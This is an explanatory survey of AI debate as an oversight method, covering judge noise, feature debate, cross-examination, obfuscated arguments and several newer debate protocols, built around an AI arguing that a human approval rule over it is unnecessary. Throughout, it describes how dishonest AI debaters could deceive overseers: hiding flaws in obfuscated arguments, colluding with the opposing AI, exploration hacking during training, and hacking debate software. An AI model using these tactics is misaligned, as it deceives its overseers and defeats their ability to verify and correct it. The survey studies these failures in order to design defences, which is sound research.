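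*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. The paper also studies judges who sometimes decide wrongly. In a standard form of machine learning, the learner is shown the answers, and if some of them are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to roughly the share that are wrong. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which a learner with a perfect judge makes *d* mistakes in total, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. A judge who is wrong only occasionally could therefore train debaters that are wrong much more often.

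### Feature debates

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a simple model called feature debate to find out when an opponent can stop a debater from misleading the judge with true but selective statements.

The world in this model is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of the features. Both debaters know all the features. They announce their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each. After *N* rounds, the judge has seen 2*N* features and estimates the answer by Bayes' rule. If the judge's estimate is *e* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives |*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁| and the second receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

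The judge can also test one feature per debate, which is enough to deter false statements about features. If a debater gives a false value, its opponent says so, and the judge tests that feature and penalises the liar. Kovařík and Carey therefore analyse only true statements. Their reasoning holds only if the opponent knows the real value, the liar cannot tamper with the test, and the penalty is larger than the gain from the lie.

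When debaters gain nothing by lying, the judge learns the correct answer if the debate has at least as many rounds as there are features relevant to the question. This is because an honest debater can reveal every relevant feature by itself, whatever its opponent does.

With one round fewer, the debate can fail badly. Suppose a two-round debate is about whether a human approved all three transfers that an AI made last night. A human did, but the judge initially thinks each had a 10% chance of approval, independently of the others. The honest debater reveals two approvals, which raises the judge's estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The dishonest debater uses its turns to state true facts about something else. The judge finishes at 10%, much closer to the dishonest answer of 0 than to the honest answer of 1, so the honest debater loses. In a third round, it would have revealed the last approval and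 won.

Some questions can't be settled until the last fact is revealed. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its switches are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge gives a 50% chance that the lamp is on until someone reveals the last switch. If switches are usually down, the judge assumes the unrevealed ones are down. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is up, the judge goes from nearly sure of one answer to nearly sure of the other.

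A dishonest debater can also stall. It might point out a gap in the main log, which looks fatal to the honest debater's case until that debater uses a turn to show that a backup covers the missing hours. Enough such distractions can use up all the honest debater's turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting a failing debate by checking whether the result depends on who speaks last. If it does, the debate is probably far from reliable at finding the truth. This test would detect the failure over the lamp, where the judge keeps changing sides, but not the one over the transfers, where the honest debater needs one more turn whoever speaks last.

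Debates can also be accurate with few rounds if most features have little effect on the answer. Suppose the first feature can shift the answer by at most half of the scale, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. Then 16 rounds keep the error within a sixteenth of the scale, even if each statement reveals only one binary digit of a feature.

### Debating the 200-step refutation

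Debating a 200-step argument that fails if any step is wrong can take far fewer than 200 rounds if debaters can make broad claims and an opponent who doesn't challenge a claim concedes it. The 2018 proposal allows this. The feature-debate model does not, although Kovařík and Carey expect that allowing it would often save time. In the dispute over the transfers, the honest debater could say that a human approved all three. The opponent would have to name one that lacked approval, and the judge would check that one.

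The AI that wants the approval rule dropped commits to all 200 steps of its argument, and the second AI looks for the first step that is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. By naming the first error, the second AI accepts every earlier step, so it can't keep objecting to one step after another. If it picks step 112, where the first AI writes that it has never acted without approval, the judge takes steps 1 to 111 as agreed and checks step 112 by counting the unapproved actions in the log. If the disputed step is too complicated to check, the first AI breaks it into smaller steps and the second AI again picks the first wrong one. If every step is true but the argument omits a fact that would overturn it, the second AI can challenge the final inference and supply the fact. If it finds no error, its best answer is to agree.

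Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, such a judge has to read at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 11 bits for 200 operations. These bits give the location of the alleged error, the disputed result and the two values from which it should follow. The steps of a safety argument are much longer and less tidy than logical operations, but in a 200-step argument the judge would still read only one step and the few it relies on. This result, too, assumes all-powerful debaters.

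The overseers' gain depends on how often the second AI succeeds. Suppose that without it, *f* is 0.5, so a convincing refutation should move them only from 10% to 17%, as before. If the second AI exposes nine out of ten of the false refutations that would have convinced them, *f* falls to 0.05 and the 17% becomes 67%. To get them to 95%, it would have to expose about 99% of those false refutations. It may also win with bad objections to correct refutations, which lowers *t*. If it defeats one in five of the correct refutations that would have convinced them, the 67% drops to 62%.

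Overseers can count on success rates like these only if, among other conditions, the second AI is about as capable as the first. A much stronger debater may tell lies that a weaker one cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would use the same model for both.

The debaters also need some evidence that neither can fake. Two AIs can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin, and they can't settle a dispute about step 112 if one of them can edit the log.

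The judge must then decide the last small dispute correctly. Irving and colleagues argue that a person who knows basic mathematics could check a single inference in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics without understanding most of the words, though they expect this idea to make readers uneasy. They also worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence are even harder to judge, because there may be no single false step to find. They suggest that debaters making such arguments state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.

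### When both debaters gain from misleading the judge

A debater will expose a lie only if it gains more from doing so than from keeping quiet. *A model of expertise* (2001) studies the incentives of human advisers in an economic model where a decision-maker consults two fully informed but biased experts, one after the other. Hearing both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If opposed experts can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

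The zero-sum reward puts the debaters on opposite sides, but rewarding them for agreeing can undo this. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the second AI has spotted a false step that it has an 80% chance of getting the judge to see. Exposing the step is worth 0.6 on average, while agreeing with the first AI is worth 0. If the overseers then try to encourage consensus by giving both debaters 1 point whenever they agree on an answer that looks good, the second AI does better by keeping quiet. Kovařík and Carey describe this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

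Even a zero-sum score doesn't protect the judge if the debaters care about something other than the score. Both are likely to care about ending the approval rule, because it constrains them both. If each AI values a win at 1 and the end of the rule at 10, the second would gain 1 and give up 10 by exposing the first. Two copies of one model are equally capable, but they are also more likely to want the same things. If the overseers in the earlier calculation think there is a 30% chance that the second AI is protecting the first in this way, they should be only 35% sure that the rule is unnecessary, instead of 67%. Irving and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a capable AI hacks the debate software so that both debaters win forever. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to if it expected to share in the result.

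Debaters with a shared interest might be able to advance it even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater often has several ways to win and can choose among them to influence what else the judge believes. In the form of debate the paper studies, this effect could be small in each round but add up over many. For example, two AIs could settle step 112 correctly while both picking examples that make the human reviewers look careless, which would lower the overseers' opinion of the approval rule.

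Training could in principle break up this kind of cooperation. If the second AI sometimes tried exposing the first, it would earn a higher score, and training would reinforce that behavior. But an AI that wanted to keep cooperating could avoid ever trying, which is called exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument works only if training explores such alternatives thoroughly, and the paper lists the lack of any guarantee of this as a major gap. According to the paper, very little is known about how serious exploration hacking is or how to prevent it.

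## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A second AI may be willing to expose the first and still lose the debate, because it has to point to the false step and may be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters can often exploit this with what they called obfuscated arguments. An equally skilled opponent knows that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong but can't locate the fatal error. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for these arguments.

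### Physics debates between people

The finding came from experiments at OpenAI in which people played the AIs. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers the second half of 2019 and compares the task to hiring a physicist. An employer who knows no physics and pays for answers that look good will get lazy and wrong answers. The researchers wanted rules under which two physicists, arguing in front of such an employer, would do best by telling the truth.

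The researchers took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water.) Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

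The early debates fell well short of that. Workers hired online rushed through the transcripts, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters were unreliable. Later the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, to get careful readers who still found the physics hard. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates, along with paid contractors. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the liar against trained honest debaters.

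### Evasion, misleading claims and double meanings

At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and liars did not need a hidden flaw because they could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

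The researchers responded by structuring the debates. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The judge then decided the last, narrow dispute. This left open who should choose the objection, since a liar could keep steering towards irrelevant ones. Eventually, the researchers settled on a rule that a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

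A liar could still make several true claims that were misleading together, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. The rules therefore let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

Double meanings were harder to deal with. One liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, would, but that displacement doesn't increase. The liar meant the ice alone when defending the increase and the whole iceberg when defending the overflow. Attempts to explain this to a judge in 250 characters often failed.

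The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning helps. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a liar who claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later the liar defends the claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, but the liar has counted 5 twice, because the range below also includes it. If the range leaves out 5, the claim is false, because the only prime in it is 7. Once the copy has answered, the honest debater knows which claim to attack.

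Overseers could use this on step 112, where the AI writes that it has never acted without approval. They would ask a copy of the AI saved at that step whether "approval" includes approval by another program. If it does, the step may be true but is little evidence of human oversight. If it doesn't, overseers can check the step against the log, which could show that it is false.

In theory, cross-examination extends what a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. People can't be copied, so the team proposed bringing in a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate. The method also works only against a liar whose meaning shifts, so it doesn't help against one who makes a precise argument without knowing where it goes wrong.

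### Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that the quick Miller–Rabin test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can be confident that the factors exist.

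Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that there are none. The debater picks a number X, chosen so that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of it, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Someone who could reliably answer such questions could find the smaller factor by halving the range about 1,000 times. A debater who guesses at every halving has practically no chance of finding it.

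The honest debater argues in turn that RSA-2048 isn't prime, based on the result of a test that has been proved reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma is enough to show the test is reliable. The liar gives the same reply that the honest debater gave about X, that one of the two parts is wrong but it doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano admit that the example is artificial and don't think it would really defeat debate. The proof for the test is fairly short, and the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that a mistake in it would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If so, the failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that the proof is right, even though the failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. They expect this difference to be much harder to see in ordinary subjects, and note that even mathematicians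 have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Building an argument on something neither side knows

The same trick works without cryptography. Suppose the approval rule is needed, so the AI has to defend the false conclusion that it isn't. The AI picks a relevant statement that neither AI can settle, such as "the company's automatic monitor would have stopped every harmful action that reviewers have blocked". It then claims that this statement is true, and that if it is true, the rule is unnecessary.

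If the monitor would have missed one of those actions, the statement is false. If it would have stopped them all, the "if" claim is false, because the rule must be needed for some other reason. The second AI knows that the rule is needed, so it knows that one of the two claims is false, but it can't tell which without knowing what the monitor would have done.

The AI can now defend each claim the same way, with a new unknown each time. Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that this gives four statements, exactly one of which is false. They also show that if every unknown has a 50% chance of being true, each statement is equally likely to be the false one. Another round gives eight statements, and eight rounds give 256, with still only one false. For ordinary language, they describe a looser method. The liar looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right,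 that has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong, and that sounds like something an honest debater would say.

An AI that lies doesn't need to know where the error in its argument is. It could sincerely believe that each of the 256 statements is almost certainly true, and that only the conclusion is false. Even if overseers could detect whether the AI believed each step, they would find nothing wrong with any of them.

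Barnes and colleagues had already worked out a numerical version, in which the opponent in the earlier debate about counting primes can't count them. Suppose both debaters know the correct total for a large range but can only estimate the counts for its parts. The liar overstates the total by 1,024 and adds 512 to its estimate for each half. Neither half looks worse, so the opponent picks one at random, and the liar splits that half in the same way. After ten splits the count in dispute is too high by about one. After 20 it is too high by about a thousandth on average, so if the estimates are good, the count the judge finally checks is very probably correct.

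### Obfuscated arguments about physics

*Debate update* includes obfuscated arguments on three physics problems, about an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. Each argument is a tree with the wrong answer at the top. Below it are sub-questions whose wrong answers together imply it, and each of those answers is supported by further sub-questions. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every statement. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying.

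A person can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. This happened to Barnes in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Without friction it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one stream goes farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The judge might have preferred the simpler argument about perpetual motion, but that would have meant weighing two large arguments against each other in an unfamiliar subject, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

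The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown that people can construct such arguments. They had come up with a number of them, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. According to a reply under *Debate update*, nobody had systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies too heavily on these debates when it cites them as a sign that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings". In a 2025 comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters had simply used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

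But the logical construction doesn't depend on those experiments, and researchers still take the problem seriously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among the remaining problems with debate, because the honest opponent can do no better than guess at random where the flaw is.

### What the judge sees

Suppose the AI's 200-step argument contains one false step and neither AI knows which it is. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the false one 5% of the time. The second AI can't tell the judge where to look, because it can only say that one step is false and that each has a 0.5% chance of being that step.

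Now suppose all 200 steps are true and the second AI is lying. It can make the same claim, that there is a mistake somewhere but it can't find it. The judge checks ten steps and finds them all correct, but this also happens 95% of the time when the argument is false.

Checking ten of the 200 steps is almost worthless here. Suppose the AI always gives a sound argument when the approval rule is unnecessary, and always gives one with a single hidden error when the rule is needed. Then *t* is 1 and *f* is 0.95. Overseers who started at a 10% chance that the rule is unnecessary should raise it to only 10.5% if they find no error. To reach even odds, they would have to check 178 steps without finding one.

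In the physics debates, a judge couldn't recognize honest arguments by features such as being shorter or more certain. One honest argument already had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. On the statements at the ends of its branches, the two debaters never disagreed by more than the difference between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement in a subject they didn't understand.

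A liar can undermine debate without winning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws just as much as about losing, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

### From PSPACE to MA

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real AIs to have. They had hoped that an AI clever enough to know an answer could also guide the judge through a small part of an argument too long to write out. The Bernoulli debate suggests why this can fail. Someone can answer the question using what they know about perpetual motion, but they can't use that knowledge to find which step in an argument about pressure is wrong.

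They concluded that when the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may use random numbers. If the answer is "yes", there is a proof that Arthur will accept with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is "no", he will accept any given proof with probability at most 1/3. He can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the check. Without the random numbers and the errors, the class would be NP, which includes the wedding seating problem. Most researchers believe that the random numbers add little or nothing to what Arthur can check.

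MA requires someone to write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano note that if the debaters can do that, they don't need a complicated debate. A model trained to imitate a human checker can instead go through every step of each debater's argument.

Two hundred steps would be easy to check this way if they were all short, but a step like the one about the automatic monitor may need a long argument of its own. If each of the 200 steps breaks down into 200 smaller ones, and each of those into 200 more, there are eight million steps to check, which is the problem debate was supposed to avoid.

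Some knowledge may have no written argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more than they can prove step by step to an outsider. Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the AI could defend the rule by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and then on each half of whichever half its opponent disputed, but in practice it wouldn't remember those results.

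### Can the judge reject arguments of this kind?

One reply is to distrust any long argument that fails if a single step fails. This is reasonable even when the AI is honest. If it has a 99% chance of getting each of 200 independent steps right, it has only a 13% chance of getting them all right.

Li and colleagues, who have since built a set of debate rules around this idea, compare two ways of claiming that most published papers on a subject support a conclusion. If a debater says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single mistake overturns the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. If the debater says that two-thirds support it when there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers counted as support must have been miscounted. One random check then has at least a 25% chance of catching an error, and ten checks have about a 94% chance, compared with 5% for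 the 200-step argument.

A judge who does this also rejects arguments that are correct but fragile, such as the honest ones in the physics debates. In another comment from 2025, Barnes wrote that the problem had always been one of completeness, because a judge can keep soundness by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. This tradeoff may be worth making for the approval rule, because wrongly dropping the rule is worse than wrongly keeping it. The drawback would be much greater under a general policy, since Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to pass.

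A commenter under *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater should open a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. This would probably work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain why factors are hard to find. It is less promising when the suspicion comes from experience. Someone who has solved many mechanics problems may feel that a solution based on forces is messier than one based on energy would be, but would find this hard to prove to a judge who has solved none. Asking whether the argument matches the AI's real reasons for its belief doesn't help either, because an honest AI that relied on intuition may also have to construct a different argument for the judge.

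*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to test whether a debater could know what it claims. In the factoring example, the second AI multiplies two primes it has chosen and gives the product to a copy of the first AI that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that this number has no factors either, the second AI produces them and wins. The test only works if the copy cannot tell the planted question from a natural one, and for some problems nobody can feasibly construct such a question. The copy can also answer "I don't know". To count that answer against the first AI, the judge would need to know that the planted question was about as hard as the original, and one of the researchers wrote in a reply under the post that they did not know how to formalise this. To apply the test to the approval rule, the second AI would have to write its own argument about oversight,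 plant an error in it, and convince the judge that the error was as hard to find as any in the original 200 steps.

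## Debate rules designed to defeat hidden flaws

Since 2023, researchers have proposed three sets of debate rules meant to stop a liar from winning with an error that neither debater can find. Under the 2023 rules, the first AI must write out its whole argument. Under the 2025 rules, it can leave most of the argument unwritten, and the second AI only has to say how likely each part is to be wrong. Under the rules published in October 2026, the first AI must use an argument that still holds if it contains a few errors, and the second AI checks parts of it at random.

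### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes debate rules designed to stop a lying AI from hiding an error. One AI writes down every step of its argument, making each small enough for a person to judge. A second AI reads all the steps and names one that it thinks is wrong. The judge decides the debate by checking only that step, using the few earlier steps it depends on.

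These rules defeat the false argument about RSA-2048 because nobody could finish writing it. To show that the number has no factor below X, the liar would have to rule out every candidate, and there are far too many. If the liar does finish an argument, the false step is somewhere in the text, and the second AI can find it by checking one step at a time.

"Doubly efficient" means both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgments stays the same whatever the argument's length. If the 200-step argument expands to eight million small steps, the AIs write and read all eight million, and a person judges only one of them. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

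People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give rules for noisy judgments. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, predicting that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second AI objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

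This version needs the conclusion to be fairly insensitive to small changes in people's answers. Suppose that shifting the probability of every answer by one percentage point shifts the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* points. The number of human answers needed then grows with *K*². *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the method stops saving human work once *K* reaches about the square root of that number. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, so the theorem shows how the number of answers grows but isn't a procedure overseers could use.

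The main limitation is that the AI must be able to produce reasoning that a person with enough time could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documenting a program thoroughly enough to answer in advance any criticism a reviewer could make. An honest AI that relies on a rule of thumb from its training may be unable to produce such reasoning. The proof also doesn't cover questions that people systematically get wrong.

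### Putting a probability on each part

In prover-estimator debate, the AI defending an answer is the prover and the second AI is the estimator. They play as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
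4. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 on that sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points when the estimator's probability is wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the score compares the estimator's probability with a human judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if the estimator favours the prover's answer.

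The estimator doesn't have to find the error. Suppose one of the 200 steps is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each has a 0.5% chance of being the one. It can then consistently give every step a 99.5% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. If the prover picks a step and says that 99.5% is too low, it gains nothing on average, because it gains 0.005 points 199 times in 200 and loses 0.995 the other time.

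A dishonest estimator can say exactly the same about a sound argument. If all 200 steps are true and the prover knows it, the prover can safely say that 99.5% is too low, but it gains only 0.005. The estimator can therefore deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

To prevent this, the honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. For the 200-step argument, ρ is 200, since 200 small doubts can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. If a claim needs the support of a majority of papers and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. An estimator that gives this claim no chance of being true must give the supporting papers an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. An honest prover who knows the papers can then pick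 one and gain at least 0.25. The rules make each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

An honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average score if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. With ρ at 4 and three rounds after the start, that minimum is 1/256. A prover that always lies averages about zero against a good estimator, whether or not its arguments are stable. So overseers who don't know whether a subject has stable arguments can still use the rules safely, although they may reject true answers. They would need hundreds of debates to distinguish an average score of 1/256 from zero.

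The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The error was in the definition of stability, which used the chance that each sub-claim is true given the sub-claims before it. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall chance of being true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

The estimator may also need a great deal of computing power, because the bound on its work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each stage. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the prover can offer only a few per stage.

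The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no way to train one, because its construction uses the true answers, which nobody has. It starts with an estimator that treats every outcome as equally likely, and uses the true answers to correct the probabilities whenever the prover has a way to beat them. After a limited number of corrections, the prover can no longer do better than chance.

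In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both roles on reading-comprehension questions, using language models with one to eight billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, more than the size of the models, but their experiments can't separate the two. The models were tiny by current standards, the sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the largest model trained for only about 120 rounds. The experiments also did not test hidden flaws, so they provide little evidence about whether a capable estimator could deal with them.

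As in the 2018 proposal, the two AIs must be well matched. Irving wrote in a comment under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. When another commenter asked about systematic human bias, such as always rating cheerful claims as probable, Irving replied that it can make the judgments unsafe before the debate rules come into play. Irving gave the example of AI-assisted safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Overseers who are tired of approving every action may have a similar bias toward believing an AI that tells them they can stop.

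### Random checks and a limit on sensitivity

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on simpler rules. Li and colleagues describe a debate in which the first AI breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second AI calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit, the first AI loses immediately. Otherwise, the second AI picks one sub-claim at random, and the first AI breaks that down. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the first AI wins if the person agrees with it.

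In the earlier example, the AI claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. If that is false and the AI says that 66 do, it has miscounted at least 17 of them. The second AI doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance of being miscounted, which is slightly more than one in four.

A person may find it too hard to judge whether a paper supports the claim. The AI could then support its answer with 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those with 99 more. If it claims a two-thirds majority at every level, a random choice at each level follows the lie at least 1 time in 4. At depth 3, one run therefore catches the lie at least 1 time in 64.

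A lying AI may win 63 of every 64 runs on average, but 293 independent runs have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Those runs require 293 judgments, while the full tree has 99³ endpoints, or about 970,000. An AI that tells the truth wins every run as long as the person judges correctly, so a single loss shows that the AI lied.

If the AI claims a bare majority of 50 papers instead, a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the one miscounted paper, or 1 in 125,000 at depth 3. If the limit on sensitivity is 4, the second AI wins immediately by pointing out that the claim is too sensitive, even if exactly 50 papers do support it.

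The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many questions a program must ask to compute an answer. The second AI gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights to make their sum, ρ, as small as possible. When 66 papers support the claim, it takes 17 errors to overturn it, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When 50 support it, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the second AI picks sub-claims at random in proportion to their weights, its chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. This ρ equals the stability of an argument in prover-estimator debate.

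| What the AI says at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a lie at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are enough | 17 | about 4 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are enough | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 200 steps are true | 1 | 200 | about 37 million |
| This one example is genuine, and one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

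With 200 steps at each level, random checking is worse than useless, because the whole tree has only eight million endpoints.

The proof treats the person's judgment as correct by definition. If people wrongly reject a true statement 1% of the time, an honest AI has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of its 293 runs. Overseers could ask several people about each endpoint and use the majority answer, but this won't help if those people all make the same mistake.

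### Every liar and every question

Under the October 2026 rules, each debater does best by playing honestly, whatever the other does. The second AI can use the same random checks against every liar, and each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of success, even against a new kind of lie.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. For every dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it, but each prover may require a different estimator. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training. A prover that found a new way to lie after training might win until the estimator caught up. Overseers face the same problem when they have practised on an older AI than the one they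 now oversee.

The two sets of rules also differ in which questions their guarantees cover. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over a collection of questions. A prover that answers 99% of 1,000 questions correctly still gets ten wrong, and one of those could be whether the approval rule is necessary. An AI that wanted to end the rule could lie about that question alone and barely lower its average score. Li and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee, which applies to each question separately, so a lie about the approval rule is as likely to fail as a lie about anything else with the same ρ and depth.

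### Why fewer judgments are not enough

Li and colleagues prove that no rules could catch the same lies with far fewer checks if the only way to find out how a person would judge something is to ask (black-box access, in computer science terms). If every level of an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* judgments, where *d* is the depth. With ρ at 4, a depth of 3 and an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 63 judgments, so the 293 runs are within a factor of five of it.

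A checker who makes too few checks will rarely look at some group of endpoints that could overturn the conclusion. A liar who knows the checker's habits can put the errors there, even if the checker can see the whole tree and has help from an honest second AI.

The lower bound counts the second AI's checks as well as the person's. The 2023 rules can work with a single human judgment because the second AI has already predicted what a person would say about each step of the argument.

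Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found in *How to Avoid Debate* that stability matters even without a second AI. To avoid assuming that two AIs are equally capable and that one is truthful, they have the overseer question a single AI and check a sample of the human judgments behind its result. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of those judgments were wrong. If the result depends on every judgment, the overseer may have to check them all. The procedure could help overseers who suspect that their second AI is protecting the first. But everyone has to agree on the exact computation in advance, whereas an AI in the debate of Li and colleagues can decide how to break down its claim as it goes.

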